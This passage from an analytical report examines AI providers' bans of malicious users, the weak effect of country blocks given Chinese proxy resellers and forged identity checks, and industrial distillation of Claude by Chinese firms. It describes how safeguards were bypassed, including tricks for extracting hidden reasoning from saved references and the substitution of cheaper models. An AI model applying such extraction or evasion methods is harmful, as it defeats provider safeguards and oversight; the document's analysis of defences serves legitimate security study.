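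Anthropic nevertheless points out that none of the attacks depended on a completely new technique. The hackers relied on stolen passwords, phishing and software that its owners hadn't updated, as hackers did before AI, but by 2026 they needed less labour because the model was doing much of the work. This makes the older test of "novel capabilities" less useful, since it checks only whether a model can tell hackers something they couldn't find elsewhere.

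Data on the 832 banned accounts support the same conclusion. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat its user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible harm. In the year to March 2026, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. Users also asked for more help with the later stages of an attack, such as finding accounts inside a victim's network.

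These figures don't measure how much AI-assisted hacking there was. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, designed the score themselves, and acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Even so, the increase is large and fits the individual cases.

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, among the operations in its September report, except for one distillation case. Anthropic says safeguards greatly limit what hackers can do with these models. But the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and Fable only became generally available in June. The hackers in the report used weaker models, which are easier to replace with open-weight ones.

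**Influence operations** have changed less. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have responded to them. An example from OpenAI suggests that reach may depend on how many followers an account already has. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts in one batch, and six of them appeared on X under different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827.

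The operations with the widest genuine reach in Anthropic's September report used radio and television stations that already had audiences, which a model can't easily supply however many posts it writes. Banning these operators from Claude slows their work, but they keep their stations.

Surveillance may be a greater concern. In the Syrian case, a Chinese user who spoke no Arabic was trying to recruit people who could report on Uyghur soldiers. Claude wrote the user's messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. The user could not have held those conversations alone, and hiring an interpreter would have been slower and involved another person in a secret operation.

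### The case for banning them anyway

Providers argue that they can sometimes stop an operation before it does any harm. An AI provider may see the operators choosing targets and writing instructions for staff, whereas a social media company usually sees propaganda only once it is circulating. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to a commercial surveillance company. The system was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real people.

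A ban has less effect once the user has built tools that work without the provider's model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the service had installed the platform on its own computers, with its own AI model. The ban stopped Claude from helping with further development, but the platform kept running. Similarly, a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without it.

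A ban is most useful against someone who still needs the model. It can interrupt a hacker in the middle of an attack, or a propagandist who needs new posts every day. It is much less useful against someone who wanted a piece of software and already has it.

The other reason to investigate these users is that providers gain intelligence. People running secret operations have pasted internal reports, staff instructions and source code into chatbots. OpenAI observed that the people behind the job fraud had probably adopted AI at every step to save time, but had exposed every step by doing so. A provider that only refused their requests, without investigating who made them, would have learned much less.

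However, once a provider bans an account, it can no longer monitor it. Investigators who wait may discover more accounts and victims, but the user can do more damage in the meantime. Anthropic compromised in its response to the Chinese hacking campaign, banning accounts as it found them while continuing to investigate the rest. Monitoring accounts may also yield less intelligence over time, because careful operators can learn from every published report what gave others away, and those with a capable model of their own can keep their most sensitive work off American servers.

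### What the reports can't tell us

The reports give no estimate of how many operations the providers missed, so the 40 networks OpenAI reported could be most of those that existed or a small fraction. If a provider reports twice as many networks the next year, misuse may have doubled, or its investigators may have become better at finding it.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases to publish, so they aren't a random sample. They probably also overrepresent careless users, because someone who tells Claude which ministry they work for is easier to identify than someone who doesn't.

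Outsiders also have difficulty checking an attribution, because the strongest evidence is often in private conversations and account records. Anthropic named no victims in its report on the Chinese hacking campaign, and published none of the internet addresses or other technical indicators that would have let security companies look for the same hackers. Readers largely have to rely on Anthropic's claim that the Chinese state was responsible.

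Anthropic's September 2026 report is better in this respect. It includes technical indicators for many cases, and some have independent support. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on how the Russian hackers took over hotel Wi-Fi systems and sent malware to guests, a method Microsoft called CaptiveCrunch. In 2023, long before Anthropic banned the account, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described products from the company linked to the Gulf profiling system. Such evidence can confirm that an operation existed, but it is much less useful for judging how much Claude helped or whether the ban made any difference.

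Some of the most striking details come from the users themselves, who may be exaggerating to impress clients or superiors. OpenAI couldn't verify one ChatGPT user's claim to work for China's Propaganda Department. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had dashboards showing millions of views, but those figures came from its own software.

The providers may also exaggerate, since a dramatic case makes their models look powerful and their investigators look vigilant. Their admissions of failure are more convincing because they gain less from them. For example, Anthropic acknowledged that in one case of Chinese state surveillance, Claude had complied over many sessions without its safeguards intervening.

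Providers could make their bans much easier to judge by publishing the dates when the accounts opened, the misuse began, the provider banned the accounts and the same people next appeared. They already have most of this information. Anthropic disclosed that the Russian drone team's accounts were opened between late 2025 and early 2026 and that the weapons work began in mid-May 2026. It didn't give the date of the ban, so even in this unusually well-documented case, outsiders can't calculate how long the team had Claude's help.

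## Do country blocks keep people out?

Providers' reports on the users they banned can't show how many other people a country block kept away. Researchers have instead looked for traces of AI in scientific papers and software, studied a temporary ban in Italy, and investigated the resellers who serve customers in China. Their work shows that many people get past country blocks, but nobody has yet worked out how much use the blocks prevent.

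### ChatGPT's favourite words

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) uses these words to estimate how many scientists were using ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI didn't allow it. If the block worked well, scientists in China, Russia and Iran should hardly have used ChatGPT.

The researchers studied two collections of preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. One contained about 234,000 preprints in biology and medicine. The other was a sample of about 106,000 from the server arXiv, mostly in computer science, physics and mathematics. Both ran from spring 2019 to March 2024.

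To build a detector, the team took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release and had ChatGPT polish them. They trained four standard text classifiers to tell the originals from the polished versions. Each classifier estimated the probability that ChatGPT had edited an abstract, and the team counted the abstract as edited if the average of the four estimates was above 50%.

The detector correctly classified 97% of the biology and medicine abstracts it hadn't seen before, and 94% of those from arXiv. It also recognised nearly all of 70 published papers whose authors had declared that AI helped with the writing, while the commercial detector GPTZero missed about three-quarters of them.

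By August 2023, an estimated 12.6% of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT use. The figure was 22.3% for preprints from China and 11.1% for those from countries with legal access. A few points of each figure are probably false alarms, because the detector also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT existed. But false alarms were about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain the gap.

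The next table shows how much higher or lower use was in blocked countries, in percentage points. In the first ten weeks, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot of its kind open to the public, so the detector was almost certainly picking up ChatGPT.

| Preprints compared | First ten weeks | November 2022 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 (not statistically clear) | +2.2 |
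| Asian countries where English isn't an official language | −0.7 (not statistically clear) | +2.2 |

The block may have had some effect at first. For this table, the researchers counted a preprint as coming from a blocked country only if all its authors worked in one. When they went by the last author, usually the senior scientist, early use on arXiv was 2.9 points lower in blocked countries. That difference was statistically clear, but it later reversed. Scientists may have needed a few weeks to find a way in.

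### Why higher use doesn't prove that the block failed

A scientist in Shanghai who has to publish in English probably gains more from ChatGPT than one in Chicago. Suppose that 40% of Chinese abstracts would have shown signs of ChatGPT without a block. The block would then have prevented almost half of that use, even though the actual share in China, 22%, was twice the figure elsewhere.

To address this objection, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English isn't an official language, such as China and South Korea. Use was still higher in the blocked countries. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since Chinese and Korean scientists may also face different amounts of pressure to publish.

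More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China and nearly all the rest from Russia and Iran, so the study mostly compares China with the rest of the world. A better test would follow one country before and after its block ended. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam between August and November 2023, but scientists there post too few preprints for a reliable comparison.

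The detector also doesn't show who used ChatGPT. Some Chinese authors might have sent their drafts to an editing company abroad that used it for them. The researchers acknowledge that scientists may be better than other people at getting around a block, or more motivated to do so.

These results are out of date. They cover GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and end before OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic introduced its ownership rule and identity checks after that. Chinese scientists also now have good domestic models that can polish an abstract, so they have less reason to get around a block for that purpose.

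Later evidence from programming suggests the opposite. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) applied a different detector to 80 million contributions to open-source projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions (small units of code) that American contributors added. The share was 21.6% in India, 15.4% in Russia and 11.7% in China.

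This is consistent with blocks reducing use, but there are other explanations. Chinese programmers who publish on an American website may not be typical, and habits differ between countries for reasons unrelated to access. Neither study can separate the effect of a block from the other ways China differs.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

A sudden ban allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can study the same people before and after it. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023, and Italians regained access on 28 April.

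*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study of the ban, found that Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation on GitHub were about 50% less likely to publish a new release of their software in the first two working days. The paper reported this as a fall in output, but broader measures of the developers' activity showed no clear change.

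The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, comparing the four working days before the ban with the four after it. They found no clear change in Italians' overall output. Experienced developers closed slightly fewer issues, which are reported bugs and other tasks. Less experienced developers became more productive, and were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban. The economists suspect that ChatGPT had been slowing the less experienced developers down with its mistakes or distracting them.

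The ban affected less experienced Italian developers, which would not have happened if they had all got around it immediately. The effect shrank within days, perhaps because they were regaining access.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. On its first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale of relative interest, then fell back over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, was about 9% higher over the week. But the economists had no daily data on VPN use and no data on how many Italians were still using ChatGPT.

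The Italian ban was also easier to get around than a long-term block. Italians could keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, and many already had ChatGPT accounts. In 2023, someone in China needed a foreign phone number as well as a VPN to open an account.

### The market in proxy access

People in China can buy access from a proxy reseller, known there as a "transfer station". The reseller holds accounts with the provider and passes customers' requests through a server outside China, so customers don't need a VPN. They don't need a foreign bank card either, because they can pay in Chinese currency through WeChat or Alipay.

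Qian (2026) investigated this market in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, partly through informal conversations with its users. Sellers operate quite openly, and online lists rank the better-known transfer stations by price and reliability.

The market has three layers:

- **Suppliers** provide what a reseller needs to hold accounts, such as the accounts themselves, foreign phone numbers and means of payment.
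- **Resellers** run the transfer stations. They take customers' money, spread requests over many accounts and replace accounts that the provider bans.
- **Customers** include students, professors, hobbyists, programmers and companies. Some of them buy in bulk and sell to others.

Hardly anyone works in all three layers. If Anthropic bans one reseller's accounts, the suppliers still have other buyers and the customers can go elsewhere. Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours.

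Transfer stations typically charge 10% to 30% of Anthropic's official rate, which is surprising because smugglers usually charge more than the legal price. A common price is one yuan, or about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic.

Some of the discount comes from misusing free trials and sharing flat-rate subscriptions among several customers, and some accounts involve stolen credit cards. Resellers can also save money by secretly providing a cheaper model. They may also earn money from customers' data, because every question and answer passes through the reseller's server. Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling these records, which others can use for distillation or fraud. Qian couldn't verify how common this is.

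*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) reports that Matt Lenhard, who investigated the reseller market, found that buyers wanted cheap tokens as well as access from blocked places. So if Anthropic started serving China at its normal prices, some customers would probably stay with their resellers.

Transfer stations aren't legal in China either, because AI services there must register with the government and pass a security assessment. Qian found that the authorities mostly leave small ones alone, while larger ones run more risk. That probably keeps resellers small, which makes them less dependable for customers but also means Anthropic has more of them to find.

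### Anthropic's identity checks

In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It requires the physical document and rejects photocopies, screenshots and digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

Osawa reported in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had "quietly flourished" in China because startups and large technology companies were getting around the restrictions. The ID checks looked like a serious threat to these unofficial customers, because a Chinese founder with a VPN and a foreign phone number can't easily produce a foreign passport with their own photo in it.

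But an identity check shows only who opened or verified an account, and someone else may use it afterwards. A reseller needs one person to pass the check for each account, and the reseller's customers never have to take it. According to Qian, suppliers responded to the checks by using forged documents and faked video, and by recruiting people in poorer countries to verify accounts in person.

The evidence for the recruitment is weak because it comes from informal conversations and desk research, but there is a documented precedent. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, required people to scan their irises, and a black market sold scans from Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each. If a verified Claude account cost a reseller an extra $30, and 30 customers shared it before Anthropic noticed, the check would add only a dollar per customer. The added cost per customer would be much higher if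 Anthropic banned the account on its first day, so the value of the check depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic detects shared accounts.

Anthropic also doesn't check every user's identity. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that the company has not disclosed what share of users face a check. Qian was still using Claude in mainland China, through a VPN to Singapore, and had not been asked for identification.

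People in China were still getting access to Claude two months after the checks began. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that users there quickly posted their impressions of Claude Fable 5 when Anthropic released it in June. It also describes frequent complaints from Chinese users whose accounts Anthropic had suspended without warning, despite their precautions. OpenAI has been less aggressive than Anthropic, according to the article, and people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international means of payment.

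### What the buyers get

Customers of an unofficial service can't see which model is answering them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether customers were getting the model they had paid for.

The team began with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 research projects that used a language model through an API, 21 used at least one unofficial service. By following the web addresses in those projects' code, the team found 17 unofficial services and 187 papers that relied on them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

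Between September and December 2025, the team closely tested three of the 17 services, checking eight models on each. To identify a model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In a trial with models whose identities the researchers knew, this method was correct 96% of the time.

Eleven of the 24 combinations (46%) failed the identity test. In three more, the answers were closest to those of the right model but differed from them by a suspicious amount. The table gives some of the failures, using the study's labels for the services.

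| Model sold | Service | Model it most resembled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, another small Chinese open-weight model |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat, which doesn't reason at length before answering |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5, a larger model |

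In four of the 11 failures, the answers most resembled those of a newer or larger model, so customers may not always have received something worse. A service could also pass the test and still perform poorly. All three services seemed to provide the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 84% when the researchers bought it from Google. The researchers suspect that the services had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering, to save money.

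Price didn't predict how closely a service matched the official one, so customers couldn't protect themselves by paying more. Service A, for example, charged the full official rate for what appeared to be an imitation of GPT-5.

The services were also hard to hold to account. Individuals who didn't reveal a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed before the researchers finished writing.

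The 46% figure may not hold for the whole market. The researchers picked three popular services that offered all the models they wanted to test. Two of those models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and none was Claude. Still, the results show that someone who evades a block may not get the blocked model.

### Whom does a block deter?

A country block makes access to a model riskier and less dependable, but it doesn't reliably raise the price, because resellers undercut the provider. The added risk and unreliability matter much more to some users than to others.

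A student or hobbyist risks little by using a reseller. If one disappears, they lose a small prepaid balance and switch to another. A weaker model may be good enough for homework, and the low price may matter more to them than quality.

**A large company** has more reason to hesitate before evading a block. It would have to trust the reseller with its data, as it would a nominee. Many companies also forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note.

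Large companies may still look for a more dependable way to get a blocked model. Ant, the Chinese financial technology company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Ant didn't need an unknown reseller, but its access depended on a company that Anthropic could identify. Anthropic's ownership rule targets this kind of access.

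**A spy or state-backed hacker** has money, patience and experience in hiding. They might avoid resellers, which keep records, but they can open accounts directly, as the Chinese and Russian operators in OpenAI's reports did. If a reseller substituted a weaker model, that would matter mostly to a hacker who needs the strongest one, and a skilled hacker is also more likely to notice.

If this is right, a country block deters cautious organisations more than malicious individuals, when a security measure should do the opposite. The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on what each group stands to lose, and no study has compared how often each gives up when blocked.

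A block can also make malicious users harder to find. When a request comes through a transfer station, Anthropic sees the reseller's internet address and account rather than the customer's. A student, a startup and a hacker may all share one account, so investigators can't easily tell how many people are using it or which requests came from the same person. Qian warns that a terrorist could hide this way too. If Chinese students could buy Claude directly, they would have less reason to use transfer stations, and the remaining customers might stand out more.

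However, the low prices would keep some customers at the transfer stations even without a block, and the block makes accounts in China easier to ban. Nobody knows how many customers would leave the transfer stations if the block were lifted, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

### What nobody has measured

The most important missing number is how many people would use a model if their country weren't blocked. Surveys of current users can't measure this because they leave out everyone who gave up. Providers could give a better estimate. For example, when OpenAI adds a country to its list of supported countries, it could publish how many new accounts people open there and how many older accounts that seemed to belong to users abroad are actually in that country. The second number would show how much people had been getting around the block.

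Nobody has a good estimate of the size of the reseller market either. Qian notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, which may partly reflect Chinese users who appear to be there. But Singapore also has many technology companies and well-paid programmers, so the ranking alone can't show how much of the use is Chinese.

The effect of the April 2026 identity checks is similarly unclear. Resellers were still offering large discounts afterwards, but no public figures compare their prices, sales or account lifespans before and after the checks. Anthropic could report how many people it asked for identification, how many passed, and how many of the verified accounts it later banned for being shared. Many such bans would suggest that resellers had learned to get past the checks, while few could mean either that the checks worked or that Anthropic wasn't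 finding the shared accounts.

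## Can a provider shut out a company that keeps opening new accounts?

Anthropic does not know who most people buying Claude through resellers are, but it has named the few companies that distil Claude on a large scale. These companies have money, skilled engineers and a commercial reason to keep trying to regain access, which makes them a difficult case for actor-level bans.

### How Anthropic identified three companies

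When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it attributed over 3.4 million of the 16 million exchanges to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and most of the rest to MiniMax.

Investigators connected the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, technical data attached to each request, and sometimes tips from other firms that had seen the same users. The clues differed by company:

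- **DeepSeek's** accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. The technical data led Anthropic to particular researchers.
- **Moonshot** used hundreds of accounts of several types, so the campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation. The data matched the public profiles of senior staff.
- **MiniMax's** activity fitted its published product plans. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

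Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, but OpenAI made a similar accusation based on its own records. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had used disguised intermediaries to get around OpenAI's restrictions.

A single request from a distiller can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some of DeepSeek's requests were more revealing. It had Claude grade responses against a marking scheme and answer questions about dissidents in ways that Chinese censors would accept.

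Knowing which company is responsible doesn't keep it out, because the company never signs up under its own name. The three companies bought access through proxy resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed distillation requests with those of other customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

### What a replacement account costs

Anthropic's February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, but usage varied widely. Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

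The number of accounts a distiller needs depends on how long each one survives:

accounts needed = answers wanted ÷ (answers per account per day × days before the ban)

Suppose a distiller wants 16 million answers, each account collects 67 a day, and a new account costs $30. The prices and rates here are invented, and the table leaves out what the distiller pays for the answers.

| Each account lasts | Answers per account | Accounts needed | Account cost per answer |
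|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 670 | About 24,000 | 4.5 cents |
| 5 days | 335 | About 48,000 | 9 cents |
| 1 day | 67 | About 240,000 | 45 cents |

Halving an account's life doubles the number of accounts needed and raises their total cost from about $720,000 to $1.4 million. A company that trains large models can afford that. If it values each answer at 20 cents, it will keep buying accounts when they last five days but stop when they last one day. Bans therefore stop the company only when a replacement account costs more than the value of the answers it will provide before the next ban.

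A provider can push a distiller towards that point by making accounts more expensive to open, finding them sooner or reducing what it gets from each one. The distiller can respond by sending more requests per day from each account, but this makes the accounts easier to notice.

### The same companies, seven months later

In September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax again, along with Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot was responsible for over 23 million in the same months. DeepSeek produced 12.1 million in 14 days, about 80 times its February total.

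Better detection may explain some of the increase, but the three companies Anthropic had publicly named were all still getting answers from Claude months later.

Alibaba had prepared for bans. Its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from ordinary homes. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one, parts of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic might have disrupted Alibaba more by finding both pools before banning either. But Alibaba was collecting up to 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so waiting would have let it collect many more.

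The companies also differed widely in how heavily they used their accounts. The last column of this table comes from dividing Anthropic's figures, assuming that the accounts shared the work equally.

| Activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
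| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded customer requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

Alibaba's accounts were busy enough to stand out, whereas Moonshot's rate of six requests a day per account looks like an ordinary person using a chatbot. At that rate, Alibaba would have needed about half a million accounts to collect 3 million exchanges in a day. So even if Anthropic can't find every account, monitoring for heavy use forces distillers to work slowly or buy many more accounts.

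### Answers collected from other people

Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Because real people wrote the requests for their own purposes, this traffic probably had fewer of the repetitive patterns that help providers detect distillation.

It also brought in users whom Anthropic would have refused. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The customer believed that Kimi would analyse the data. DeepSeek also passed on requests that exposed working passwords for a Russian government database.

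SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries between Claude and its users. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped this, because other people had already collected the answers. MiniMax used a shell company to run its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### Reducing what an account yields

Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before its final answer, because a student model can learn more from how a problem is solved than from the solution alone. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning. Its API also returns a coded reference to the full version, which Claude can use later in the same conversation.

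Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to convert them back into the full reasoning. Another company asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique. Most failed, so it built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

OpenAI had the same problem. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated the company's models into revealing reasoning that OpenAI had hidden, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases.

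Both companies have since made this harder. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the messages before Claude's saved reasoning, a common trick for getting Claude to reveal that reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. In Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic describes this as a 10- to 100-fold fall in the amount of reasoning extracted.

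If a distiller values only the model's reasoning, cutting the amount it gets from an account to a tenth has the same effect as cutting how long the account lasts to a tenth. Limiting the reasoning also works on accounts that the provider hasn't identified.

OpenAI published its own results in November. In its internal tests, attackers extracted reasoning from earlier prompts 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026). For reasoning about the current prompt, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary.

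These results are impressive, but both companies were measuring their own defences. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and OpenAI's tests used six attacking models, whereas real distillers keep inventing new methods. DoNews reports that OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation in 2026. If that is right, distillers still thought replacement accounts were worth buying for much of the year.

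A large percentage cut may also leave plenty of data. If Anthropic's measures had removed 90% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 15 million would have remained, almost as many as the February total for three companies. A 99% cut would have left 1.5 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the reported reduction applies to reasoning rather than whole exchanges. But Anthropic's research found that distillation could bring significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

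Small projects need far fewer answers from a frontier model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They turned these into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train an Alibaba model. A handful of accounts could supply that many answers in a few days, before a provider had much chance to notice.

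### Who bears the cost of these defences?

Hiding a model's reasoning affects every customer. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, since it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. OpenAI's case for hiding it is that student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries. Both points can be true, in which case honest customers lose some ability to monitor their agents because a few companies were copying the provider's models.

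Detection also flags some innocent users by mistake. Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*). At a hypothetical 100 million innocent requests a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 mistakes. Most of these mistakes would presumably be minor if Anthropic only blocked the request, but much more serious if it banned the account.

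A provider's defences can also send distillers to less protected models, including those of other companies. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, but gave up because the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards on those weaker. Protecting the newest model is still worthwhile, since it has the most to copy, but distillers can turn to whichever American model is least protected and still good enough for them.

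### What the US government has done

In April 2026 the White House promised to help AI companies share information and develop best practices against distillation, and to explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) mocked officials for committing only to "exploring" penalties.

That June, Anthropic complained to members of Congress that Alibaba had run a "brazen" campaign weeks after the White House's announcement. Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, some of which must also be in its September total. It urged the government to penalise such companies and noted that Alibaba does business in the United States and is listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

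Alibaba therefore has much more to lose than its Claude accounts. If the government threatened its American business, distillation could become unprofitable even with cheap replacement accounts. Uren thinks action against particular companies is more promising than trying to dismantle the reseller market, because too many people are making money from it.

In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Uren doubts that it will risk the wider relationship with China over distillation.

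The Entity List probably doesn't cover use of a hosted model, so listing DeepSeek would have served mainly as punishment. Treasury sanctions would cover that use, but sanctioning a group as large as Alibaba would also hurt many American investors and trading partners who had nothing to do with distillation.

In September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA issued their advisory on distillation, which accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. An advisory can help other providers and cloud companies recognise the same methods, and it means the accusation doesn't come only from competitors. But it imposes no penalty, so by itself it does little to make distillation more expensive.

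### Is distillation theft?

Distillation is common in many countries and is not in itself illegal, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, though it can breach a provider's contract. But using fake identities or stolen payment cards can be a crime, whatever the user does with the model's answers.

American and Chinese officials discussed the issue in Chengdu in July 2026. The Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against actual theft but made no firm commitments.

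Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry. The Chinese government encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but the documents don't include instructions for companies to copy American models. Much of the practice was quite open, and researchers from Alibaba and the food delivery company Meituan described in published papers how they had used OpenAI's models to produce training material.

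American companies have copied too. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers who accused it of training on pirated books (Fortune, 2026). Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, adds that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. This comparison is weaker because a company that publishes its weights expects others to use them. Anthropic's past conduct helps explain why appeals to intellectual property don't persuade some critics, though it doesn't make fraudulent accounts acceptable.

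Anthropic's stronger argument is that a student model can acquire Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In its own research, distilled models gained dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. If that finding holds up, a provider can't prevent this by blocking only dangerous questions, because ordinary programming and reasoning tasks transfer some of the same ability.

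Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and the US government and Chinese developers each have an interest in their own version.

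### Did the measures delay Chinese models?

By late November 2026, Chinese developers were showing signs of struggling. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month. Blocks on distillation had already delayed the work, and the new American rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters.

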